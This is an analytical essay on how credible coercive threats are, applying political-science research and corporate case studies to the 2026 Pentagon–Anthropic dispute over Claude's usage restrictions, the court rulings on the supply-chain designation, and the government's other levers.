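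Threats made without a show of force succeeded 12.5 percent of the time, and threats accompanied by one succeeded four times as often. This fits the theory that costly signals persuade. Part of the gap may exist because challengers who mobilize care more about the issue and would have done better anyway. But the success rate without a show of force was low even though quick concessions, which leave the challenger no time to mobilize, should have raised it.

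Democracies did no better than other states. They did slightly worse in the table, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in four. If audience costs make threats believable, elected leaders should have an advantage, because voters can punish them for backing down. Sechser takes this result, together with the one for shows of force, as a reason to doubt Fearon's conclusion that leaders do better by tying their hands than by sinking costs. The test is crude, since some autocrats also answer to people who can remove them. Still, the results give little support to the idea that a televised deadline is enough to make a threat work.

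### Why the American record looks worse

Pauly collects three estimates of how often US threats have succeeded: 18, 29 and 31 percent. He also cites an average of 35 percent across the major studies of coercion. All four figures are lower than Sechser's 41.4 percent, more because of how the studies count than because of American diplomacy.

The estimates come from different kinds of evidence. The lowest is from a 1978 book by Barry Blechman and Stephen Kaplan on occasions when the United States used its armed forces for political effect without going to war. The 29 percent estimate is from a volume of case studies edited by Alexander George and William Simons. It represents two successes in seven crises, so one more success would have raised it to 43 percent. Editors tend to choose dramatic crises for such books, and crises become dramatic when the target resists.

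Researchers also disagree about what counts as a failed threat. Sechser criticizes Walter Petersen's earlier dataset for treating every war between states as a failed compellent threat. Egypt and Syria, for example, made no demand before attacking Israel in 1973, so no threat had failed. Counting such wars makes threats look less effective than they are.

Finally, the United States is nearly always the stronger side, so the fairest comparison in Sechser's data is the 36.2 percent success rate of challengers that outspent their targets. The remaining gap is small for samples of this size. Pauly thinks strength itself makes threats less likely to work, because a state that can punish at will has trouble credibly promising not to punish a target that complies.

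### Threats that leave no record

All these rates cover only recorded threats. More than 90 percent of Sechser's cases appear in a contemporary public news source such as the *New York Times*. A threat that works in a private meeting may never appear in such a source, because the target does not want to publicize that it gave in and the challenger does not need to.

Suppose a government privately threatens 100 companies. Sixty comply, and nobody else hears about it. The government then repeats its threat in public against the other 40, and ten of them comply. In total, 70 of the 100 companies complied, but a newspaper reader would know of only ten successes in 40 threats and conclude that threats work a quarter of the time. The public threats did worse because the companies most willing to comply had already done so.

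Political scientists call this a selection effect, and it can even reverse the apparent influence of a cause. Fearon showed that when a state threatens to defend a smaller country, an alliance between the two may be correlated with failure. Aggressors who take alliances seriously leave such countries alone, so those who start a crisis anyway are the ones the alliance did not deter. A similar effect could explain Sechser's result for military spending. Small states that fear a large one often give way before it explicitly threatens them, so the states in the dataset tend to be the stubborn ones.

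Missing records can also make threats look more effective than they are. Sechser points out that the two most widely used datasets on international conflict, which record cases of military action or a heightened risk of war, may leave out both threats that worked immediately and threats that the target ignored. Nobody knows which group is larger. This problem is worse for deterrence, because a country that does not attack may never have meant to. The higher success rates that other scholars report for deterrent threats, 50 and 59 percent, are therefore weak evidence that deterrence is easier than compellence.

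The Anthropic dispute illustrates the selection effect. Anthropic had already given up most of its usage restrictions in private talks, so the February ultimatum concerned only the two restrictions the company cared about most. An observer who counts only the ultimatum records a failure and misses the earlier concessions.

### Four disputes with companies

In April 1962 President Kennedy forced the American steel industry to take back a price increase within three days. His administration had just persuaded the steelworkers' union to accept a modest contract, believing that the companies would then hold their prices. On April 10 U.S. Steel's chairman, Roger Blough, came to the White House and handed Kennedy a statement announcing an increase of about $6 a ton, or 3.5 percent. Most of the other large producers followed the next day. Kennedy wanted the increase reversed, and told a press conference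 that the companies had shown "utter contempt for the interests of 185 million Americans."

Kennedy's officials started hurting the companies, though he set no deadline and did not try to take over the mills as Truman had in 1952. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation, FBI agents woke reporters at night to ask about a steel executive's remarks, and the Pentagon began steering orders to producers that had not raised prices. Officials also telephoned executives at Inland Steel, a smaller producer in Chicago, and urged them not to raise prices. On April 13 Inland announced it would keep its old prices. Bethlehem Steel withdrew its increase that afternoon, and U.S. Steel followed within hours.

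The companies complied in full, but partly because of competition, since U.S. Steel would have lost customers to Inland whatever the government did. The success was also temporary, because in April 1963 the companies raised prices on selected products and Kennedy let them.

Yahoo's dispute with the government took place in secret. A law passed in August 2007 let officials order internet companies to hand over the communications of people believed to be abroad, without individual warrants. Yahoo refused the orders it received that autumn, arguing that they violated the Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches. The government took the company to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which told Yahoo to comply in April 2008. Yahoo appealed and kept refusing. The government then asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. The fine would have totaled about $26 million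 after four weeks and more than $400 million after eight.

Yahoo started complying in May and lost its appeal in August. The following January, the appeals court published a redacted opinion that did not name the company, and the public did not learn that it was Yahoo until 2013. For five years, an outsider listing compellent threats could not have included this one, which had succeeded completely against a large American company.

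Apple had the opposite experience in 2016. On February 16 a federal magistrate judge ordered the company to help the FBI open an iPhone used by one of the two attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, the previous December. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, and the FBI wanted Apple to write software that would disable this protection. Apple risked contempt of court if it disobeyed. In March the Justice Department hinted that it might instead demand Apple's source code and electronic signature, which would let the FBI write the software itself.

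Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, published a refusal as soon as the order came out, arguing that such a tool would endanger every iPhone owner. Two weeks later, a judge in Brooklyn denied a similar government request in a drug case. On March 21, the government asked to postpone the next day's California hearing. It dropped the case a week later because an outside party had helped the FBI get into the phone.

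The threat failed, and the FBI got the data without Apple's cooperation. This is brute force in Schelling's sense, although it involved no violence. The government had wanted a precedent as well as the contents of one phone. The Justice Department's inspector general later reported that the head of an FBI unit was unhappy about the breakthrough because it ended the case against Apple. No court settled whether the government could have forced the company to write the software.

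The largest group of cases comes from 2025, when President Trump signed executive orders against law firms associated with his political rivals. According to States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2026), the orders were meant to strip the firms' lawyers of security clearances, restrict their access to federal buildings and cancel the firms' government contracts. They were also meant to make federal contractors disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. A firm could therefore lose private clients as well as government work.

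The orders cited the firms' past clients and hiring but did not specify what a firm could do to have the punishment lifted. A way out became clear when Paul Weiss, one of the targets, made a deal and Trump withdrew the order against it. Eight more firms settled before receiving an order. According to Best Law Firms' *Trump Administration Hopes to Revive Executive Orders Targeting Law Firms*, the nine agreed to change or scrap diversity programs, hire lawyers from across the political spectrum and do free legal work for causes the administration favored. In *Big Law sold out to save itself* (2026), Marc Elias, a Democratic election lawyer and harsh critic of the deals, puts the free work at $940 million in total.

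Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued instead, and all four won in the district courts, where judges repeatedly found the orders unconstitutional. The Justice Department told the appeals court in March 2026 that it would abandon its appeals, then decided to pursue them. Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Seek to Extend Win Streak in DC Appeal* reports that the department argued that the president has the constitutional authority to revoke security clearances. After the May hearing, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* thought this argument was one of the government's better chances of preserving part of the orders.

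The firms that settled have not had to deliver everything they promised at once. Kirkland & Ellis promised $125 million of free work in April 2025. By November 2026 it had done nearly $12 million of work for the administration, according to CBS News' *Law firm that reached deal with Trump has provided nearly $12 million* (2026). Elias adds the firm's own estimate that it did another $18.7 million of work for outside clients in the favored causes. If both amounts count, Kirkland had delivered about a quarter of its promise in 19 months.

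The deals did not end the pressure either. Techdirt's *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* (2026) argued in July that they had led to new fights with the president. In November, Scripps News' *Trump unsuccessfully pressured law firms to work for free* (2026) reported that Trump had tried and failed to get free work from a major firm while defending his renovation projects in Washington.

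The deals also gave the other firms an argument. If the government stops treating a firm as a danger to the country once the firm promises free legal work, judges have reason to doubt that it was dangerous before. WilmerHale and Jenner & Block cited Paul Weiss's settlement in their appeal briefs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Fight DOJ Bid to Revive Orders* (2026).

The success rate of the threats against law firms also depends heavily on which firms are counted. One of the five firms that received an executive order settled, a success rate of 20 percent. Adding the eight that settled before receiving one raises the rate to nine out of 13, or 69 percent. Neither figure includes firms that quietly turned away clients the president disliked, though some very likely did.

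### What is different about companies

These disputes are too few, and too skewed toward famous cases, to yield a success rate for threats against companies. They also can't show whether a stronger government does worse, because the US government is far stronger than any of these targets. The finding about shows of force seems to apply better to companies. Kennedy's officials had already begun moving steel orders when the companies gave in, and the eight law firms that settled early had watched Trump punish others. But Apple held out against a court order, so a government's first hostile step is not always enough.

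The largest difference between states and companies is that a company can take the government to court. A state under threat can normally only comply or resist, while a company can ask a judge to block the punishment and keep working in the meantime. Four law firms benefited from this option. In the model, it lowers both the chance that a company is punished for refusing and the harm if it is.

Courts can also make a threat stronger, as they did in Yahoo's case. Once a judge had ruled, Yahoo could hardly doubt that it would be fined if it kept refusing. It could also be fairly sure that the fines would stop when it complied, because judges impose such fines to secure compliance. Few governments can promise as reliably on their own that the penalties will end. A lab that would resist a minister's threat might therefore reasonably give in to the same demand from a court.

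A threat can hurt a company as soon as it becomes public, before the government has done anything, because owners and customers can leave. Shareholders can sell, and partners in a law firm can take their clients to a competitor. This probably explains some of the early settlements better than the orders' legal strength does. Customers can also give a company a reason to resist. Apple marketed privacy, so giving in would have hurt its business. Yahoo's customers didn't know about the dispute, so they couldn't reward the company for resisting or punish it for giving in.

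A company also can't fight back with weapons. Military threats are hard to believe in large part because a state that goes to war risks its own people's lives. An agency that cancels a contract risks a lawsuit, bad publicity and the loss of a supplier. Governments therefore risk less when they carry out threats against companies, and companies should believe those threats more readily than Sechser's figures suggest.

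A company still has to live under the government that threatened it. U.S. Steel would need the goodwill of government antitrust lawyers long after 1962, and a lab that gives way on one contract will still need licenses, security clearances and government customers. States also depend on their rivals, but rarely in so many ways at once. A company's dependence gives it strong reasons to avoid a fight, but also makes it hard for the government to convincingly promise that it won't demand more after a single concession.

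### Is coercion the wrong framework?

Some scholars think the poor record of threats reflects a flaw in Schelling's whole approach. Womack, in *Contra Schelling*, argues that Schelling wrote for a world in which a superpower could give orders within its own camp and security mattered most. Today a country threatened by one partner can turn to its many others. Womack compares coercion to gunpowder, which explodes only when confined. A country that bullies one partner also alarms the rest, so it can lose more than it gains even when the target gives in. His main example is Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which he thinks would have isolated Russia even if Kyiv had fallen quickly.

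The best reply to Womack is that Schelling required the threatened harm to be "avoidable by accommodation" as well as painful. An army sent to replace a government gives that government no way to avoid the harm by complying, so the invasion of Ukraine looks more like brute force than compellence. Womack disagrees because Russia wanted to change how Ukraine behaved. Pauly attributes many failures to coercers who did not assure their targets that complying would avert the harm, which is a reason to use Schelling's theory more carefully. Threats by the stronger side also failed in most of Sechser's cases, which end in 2001. The changes Womack describes had not gone very far by then, so they cannot easily explain those failures.

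Womack is more persuasive about bystanders. Schelling's examples usually have two parties, whereas the law firms' clients, Apple's customers and the other steel producers all affected how those disputes ended. But Womack's point about confinement suggests that domestic companies are easier targets than states. Vietnam can balance Washington against Beijing, while an American lab with its staff, data centers and largest customers in the United States cannot easily move abroad. Its ability to resist comes mostly from the courts and the government's need for its product.

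## Which threats a government can carry out against a lab

The courts protect a lab much better against some punishments than against others. In February, Hegseth threatened Anthropic with a supply-chain-risk designation and an order under the Defense Production Act. He could also have stopped buying from the company. Officials can also restrict a lab's exports or pressure the companies that supply its chips and data centers.

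### Ending the contract

The Pentagon can drop a supplier almost whenever it likes. The government can normally end a federal contract for its own convenience. It must pay for work already done, but not for the profits the supplier expected. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on almost everything but called the Pentagon "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice."

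The main legal limit is the First Amendment. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that officials generally may not end a contractor's work to punish it for what it says, although judges weigh the contractor's speech against the government's interests as a customer. When Lin asked the government's lawyer whether it would be unconstitutional to cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, the lawyer would not answer yes or no. Such retaliation is hard to prove if the agency also has an ordinary reason to end the contract.

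A lab can easily believe a threat to cancel a contract, but the loss may be small. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. Fortune, citing a securities filing, reported in November 2026 that the company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, or about $185 million a day. To hurt the company much, the government needed a punishment that would affect its other customers.

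### Two laws for excluding a supplier

Hegseth signed two designation letters because two federal laws each let the Pentagon exclude a risky supplier. Small differences in wording between the laws decided the court cases.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 2018 procurement-security law (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotaging a system, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting it | Much the same, plus extracting data or "otherwise manipulat[ing]" a system |
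| Main safeguards | A finding that no gentler measure is reasonably available, and an explanation to Congress | Similar findings, plus advance notice to the supplier unless the matter is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Struck down on August 27 | Upheld on September 25 |

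A designation works quickly. Anthropic received its letters eight days after Hegseth's threat, and they took effect at once. Challenging them took longer. The 2018 law gives a supplier 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed there and in California on March 9. On March 26, Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation in the California case. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, so that one stayed in force.

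### The California ruling

In August, Lin granted summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. Her central finding was that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

To prove retaliation, a company must show that the Constitution protects what it said, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government argued that Anthropic had only been bargaining over a contract, but Judge Lin held that the limits on government use of AI are a matter of public concern even when they come up in contract talks. The government did not dispute that its actions would deter speech.

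Lin found the motive largely in the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance," and Michael's memorandum treated the company's public statements as grounds for distrust. The record showed no concern about supply-chain risk before the talks became public. Officials also announced the punishment on social media before starting the paperwork, which Lin thought made little sense except to make an example of the company.

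The government could still have won by showing that it would have done the same to a company that refused quietly. Its lawyers said it would have, but they had also written that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided punishment by signing on February 27.

If she was right, the assurance in Hegseth's ultimatum was nearly worthless, because the chance of punishment after complying (q in the earlier model) was close to the chance of punishment after refusing (p). This may read too much into a legal brief. Lawyers defending a decision months later will use whatever arguments they can, and Michael was still sending contract language in March. But another lab that reads the brief has reason to wonder whether signing would protect it from punishment.

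Lin also found that the government had violated due process by damaging Anthropic's reputation and its eligibility for federal work without first hearing its side. She relied partly on an August D.C. Circuit ruling that required advance notice for Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. Notice could have made a difference for Anthropic, because Michael's main fear was that it would disable Claude during an operation, which it has no technical means of doing. He repeated the claim in a declaration on March 17 and left it out of another a week later. By the summer the government was arguing instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude.

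Lin read section 3252 as covering covert attacks, not an open refusal to accept a contract term. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules. It did not tell Congress which gentler measures it had considered. The rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Anthropic lost only its claims against some agencies that had done little or nothing and its claim that Trump had exceeded his powers.

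Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. This is a fair worry, since an officer cannot easily plan around a restriction whose limits are open to dispute. But it is mainly a reason to change suppliers, which Lin's ruling allows.

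### The D.C. Circuit ruling and the dissent

The D.C. Circuit was more cautious from the start. In April, the judges refused to suspend the designation, though they acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions" and that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets AI during a war. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that at the May hearing two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all.

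On September 25, in case No. 26-1049, Katsas and Rao ruled for the Pentagon. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The majority's argument depended on two verbs in the 2018 law, which covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a system so as to "deny" its function. Katsas gave both words neutral meanings, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. He read "manipulate" as skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow it. Under those readings, a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks does both. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

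Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. Lin had looked at one such episode, from 2025, and found nothing sinister. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

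Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no back door or remote kill switch. Katsas replied that the company still shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber." According to Bot Mutiny, the majority also held that Hegseth did not have to look for a less severe measure and could make a clean break without studying every contractor's use of Claude.

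The majority found no harm in the lack of advance notice. The Pentagon had sent its supporting materials on March 19, and Hegseth had considered Anthropic's response before refusing on June 3 to change his mind. The majority also rejected the free-speech claim. It agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

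Henderson dissented over the meaning of "manipulate." Because the word appears in the law beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function," she thought it had to mean something similar, an intentionally subversive act that relies on deception. She found support for this in the law's legislative history. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own.

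Henderson's reading fits the law's purpose better, since Congress was worried about hidden tampering and a restriction written in a contract is not hidden. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant. The majority's best argument is that the 2018 law refers to "any person," while section 3252 requires an adversary. Katsas used this difference to avoid a direct conflict with the California court, writing that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

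The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking, and Katsas found that it had excluded the company for not signing. Hegseth had made signing his condition before the deadline, which supports Katsas's finding, but his announcement afterward was mostly about the company's attitude, which supports Lin's.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It warned in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also argued that Hegseth unlawfully skipped advance notice and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's ruling and earlier precedents. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Clearinghouse.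 On November 20 Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Agreeing to rehear the case would not by itself lift the designation.

### How the rulings affect the next threat

Lin's ruling makes the threat of a broad punishment imposed in anger less credible. A lab that receives another ultimatum like February's can expect a judge to block a government-wide ban within weeks, which also reduces the harm, H. If a lab would lose 100 over a year of punishment and the losses build up evenly, it loses only about 8 if a judge suspends the punishment after a month. But officials could make a retaliation claim much harder to prove next time by saying less in public, completing the paperwork first and citing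 only the contract term.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes a narrower threat more credible. While the ruling stands, the Pentagon can exclude a lab from its supply chain for openly enforcing a usage restriction, without showing any bad motive. It can also cite urgency and give its reasons later. Courts will probably leave the exclusion in force during the lawsuit, as they did here. A lab in a similar dispute should therefore raise its estimate of p for this punishment.

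The ruling's effect on the assurance that compliant labs won't be excluded is less clear. If the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company would not sign, then a lab that signs should be safe. But the majority also treated Anthropic's control over training as part of the risk, and every lab has that control over its own models. A secretary who wanted another concession from a compliant lab could cite the same passage.

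### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth never carried out his DPA threat. By February 27 the administration had apparently dropped it in favor of the designation, according to Lawfare. Unlike a designation, a DPA order would make a lab keep supplying the government. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, shows that the legal strength of such an order depends on what the government demands. Rozenshtein is a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but he gives the government's arguments considerable credit.

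An order for priority access to an existing model has the strongest legal basis. The act lets the president require companies to fill defense orders first, and agencies regularly use this power, including for software. If computing power were scarce, such an order could be valuable to the government and harm a lab's other customers. Priority access would not have helped Hegseth, because the dispute was over terms.

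It is less clear whether the government could order Anthropic to supply the same model without usage restrictions. The act also lets the president require companies to accept contracts, and lets him "allocate" goods and services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary for national defense. The government would argue that Claude without the restrictions is the same product on different terms. Anthropic would argue that the restrictions are part of the service and that it sells no version without them. Regulations let a company reject a priority order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can override that. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation slightly favors the government, although presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War.

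Anthropic's best evidence in the designation cases would hurt the company here. Anthropic persuaded Lin that the restrictions are only written terms, which it cannot enforce once the Pentagon has a model. That is close to admitting that removing them would not change the product. Anthropic also already gives national security customers looser terms than everyone else, so it can evidently adjust its terms of sale.

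The government would have the weakest case if it ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the Defense Production Act (DPA) does not clearly let the president make a company build something it does not sell. Courts have recently been skeptical of agencies that claim vast powers under vague laws. The government could reply that the DPA's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. It would also have a stronger basis than the FBI had against Apple, because the DPA explicitly grants power to compel production. But a lab could also argue that training is expression protected by the First Amendment, and no court has settled whether it is.

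An order under the Defense Production Act could take effect immediately. Willful disobedience is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, so Rozenshtein expects a lab to comply under protest and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days. The government would lose little by ordering priority access or changed terms, since it would keep the product. Retraining would depend on researchers who may object to the work, and officials would struggle to tell whether they had done it well. Congress must renew the act periodically, and the extension in force when Hegseth made his threat ran only through September 2026.

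Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behavior. The threat did not change it, and legal uncertainty may be one reason. When a court is about as likely to strike down an order as to uphold it, a lab with good lawyers has some reason to wait before complying.

### Export controls

Export controls, which the government used in a June 2026 directive, can hurt a lab while letting the government keep its own access to the lab's models. Under a 2018 law, the Commerce Department can require a license to send software or technical knowledge abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee inside the United States can also count as an export, which matters to labs because many of their researchers are foreign citizens. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls to the weights (the numbers that make up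 a trained model) of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration withdrew the rule that May.

The Commerce Department can act quickly because it can impose a license requirement on a single company by letter. In April 2025 it told the chipmaker Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its H20 chips to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. Officials said in July that they would allow the sales, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue in exchange for the licenses.

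Courts offer little protection against this threat. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the law that Lin used to strike down the section 3252 designation, so a lab would have to argue that officials had exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. The lab could still claim retaliation, but judges are especially deferential when foreign policy is involved. Carrying out the threat would mainly hurt the lab, its foreign customers and American influence abroad. Because the Pentagon could keep using the lab's models, this threat is more credible than one that would require it to stop using them.

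### Pressure through suppliers

Hegseth made the most sweeping demand in his February 27 post, ordering military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. Anthropic trains and runs Claude largely in data centers belonging to Amazon and Google, and both companies sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Read literally, the order would have made them choose between the military and one of their largest AI customers, and it could have stopped Anthropic from operating.

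The government conceded in court that no law authorized the order. But a cautious contractor may obey before a judge rules, and several law firms told clients it might be best to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. Lin noted that the Pentagon could also enforce such an order quietly, by giving future contracts to companies that had complied. The Pentagon's lawyer had refused to agree to an injunction against this part of the post, saying the department would "take action as needed."

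Public pressure of this kind is relatively easy to challenge. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the National Rifle Association could sue a New York official for allegedly pushing insurers to drop the group because of its views. Private pressure is harder to prove. That year the court also dismissed claims that federal officials had pushed social media companies to remove posts, because the plaintiffs could not show that the officials had caused the removals. If an official privately persuaded a chip supplier to move a lab down its waiting list, the lab might never learn why its order was delayed.

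The Pentagon depends on the big cloud companies at least as much as on any lab, so it cannot easily threaten to stop buying from them. Amazon and Google had also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so they would have lost money by obeying. Pressure is more likely to work on a smaller contractor that uses Claude for convenience and can switch.

### What punishing Anthropic costs the government

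If the Pentagon loses Claude, the copies already running on classified systems keep working, because Anthropic cannot access them. The harm to the Pentagon grows as better versions come out that it cannot install, until a replacement is ready. By late February, xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work.

Other parts of the government acted as if they needed Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model offered for defensive cybersecurity. Senior White House officials met Amodei on April 17 to discuss working together on it. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA began deploying it around the same time. The NSA belongs to the Pentagon, so part of the department that had labeled Anthropic a security risk was apparently adopting its newest model. The government offered Lin no evidence to explain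 this.

Contractors bear another part of the cost. Their trade associations told the court of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray," and said that members would have to rebuild products that included Claude. The Pentagon will presumably pay some of this expense through higher prices. The associations also said that their members feared similar treatment. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, as did former military service secretaries and retired senior officers.

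The government carried out its threat despite these losses. Officials may have misjudged them, or expected other agencies and companies to bear most of them. The exceptions for critical systems and the interest in Mythos suggest that a complete break would have caused greater losses than officials were willing to accept.

### What the designation cost Anthropic

Anthropic told the California court that if the full set of punishments stood, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It estimated that this would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." These forecasts came from a company seeking an injunction, but the government did not rebut them.

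The documented harm is much smaller. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express doubts about working with it, and investors raised similar concerns. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Defense contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to stop using it. Nobody has published a total for Anthropic's lost business.

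Meanwhile, Fortune reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion for Anthropic, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The growth rates in the same report imply about $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $4.7 billion in the first, or roughly $33 billion in nine months. The government had already cited news of this growth to argue that the designation had not damaged Anthropic's reputation.

Lin gave that argument little weight, because her injunction had suspended the broadest punishments after 27 days. The later figures mostly reflect a period when Anthropic was subject only to the D.C. designation, which covers Pentagon work. We can't infer from them what would have happened if every military contractor had stopped dealing with Anthropic, let alone if it had lost its data centers.

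Growth also doesn't show how much larger revenue would otherwise have been. If the designation cost Anthropic $1 billion in the third quarter, revenue would have been $18 billion without it, and the company would have looked very successful either way. The slowdown in quarterly growth, from about 144 percent to 47 percent, is also poor evidence of harm, because hardly any company could keep more than doubling its revenue every three months.

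The figures show that Anthropic could survive the punishment that took effect. They also suggest that this kind of threat weakens as a lab's commercial business grows. A loss of $3 billion would have been almost two-thirds of Anthropic's first-quarter revenue but less than a fifth of its third-quarter revenue. A smaller lab, or one that sells mostly to the government, would have been far less able to withstand the same punishment.

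The third quarter ended five days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, so that quarter's results include almost none of the ruling's effects. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers have since advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Any business Anthropic loses because of that advice will appear in later results.

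## How contradictory threats change the outcome

On February 24 Hegseth threatened Anthropic with two seemingly incompatible punishments: an order under the Defense Production Act (DPA) to keep supplying Claude, and a designation that would have excluded Claude. Several people with no stake in the company agreed with Amodei that the threats were contradictory. It is harder to say whether the contradiction weakened the ultimatum, partly because the government was inconsistent in more than one way.

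### Essential and dangerous

The best-known objection came from Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI and helped write its AI Action Plan. In remarks to Politico quoted in The Daily Beast's *‘Incoherent’ Pentagon Pete’s Ultimatum Deemed ‘Insane’* (2026), Ball said Hegseth was telling the Pentagon's suppliers that they could not use Anthropic's models while saying that the Pentagon itself must. He called this "incoherent" and said doing both would be "a whole different level of insane." Katie Sweeten, a technology lawyer and former Justice Department official, made the same point. The Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball is a senior fellow and which later backed Anthropic in court, summarizes his argument as saying that Anthropic cannot be a threat to expel, as the designation implies, if Claude is too vital to lose, as the DPA implies.

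Ball did not object to the Pentagon dropping Anthropic. According to Gizmodo, he thought it had every right to cancel its contracts.

The two premises are more compatible than Ball allows. A government can need a product and distrust its maker, and the distrust matters more when the need is greater. It can then sensibly try to take control of the supply or find another supplier. So Hegseth could consistently have called Anthropic both essential and unreliable. The conflict comes from the kind of risk that a designation implies. The law he cited first is about sabotage, and nobody who suspects a company of planning sabotage would force it to supply more software.

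### Using a product called a risk

The government's conduct also conflicted with its threat. Before the deadline, a defense official told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic because "we need them and we need them now," The Daily Beast reported. Hours after the break with the company, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, and Duffy notes that the American military used Anthropic's tools in the war. In April, according to news reports cited by the California court, the White House budget office began setting up rules to let agencies use Anthropic's Mythos.

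Michael's March 2 memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. If the Pentagon's leaders had believed that, they probably would not have gone to war with Claude running on their classified systems.

The phase-out is easier to defend. No military can immediately replace software it depends on, and the removal order put nuclear weapons and missile defense first, which is where someone who was truly worried about Claude would start. Continuing to use the current version is also compatible with the government's later argument that Anthropic might tamper with a future one.

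### Who was making the demand

*Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem*, a commentary from the free-market R Street Institute, concludes in a section on "The Week's Incoherence" that neither the DPA threat early in the week nor the designation on Friday reflected a genuine policy assessment. It also cites an Axios report that Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal as Hegseth was posting the designation on X. A source familiar with the talks said the deal would have let the government collect and analyze Americans' location data, web-browsing history and financial information, which is close to the use Amodei had publicly refused the day before.

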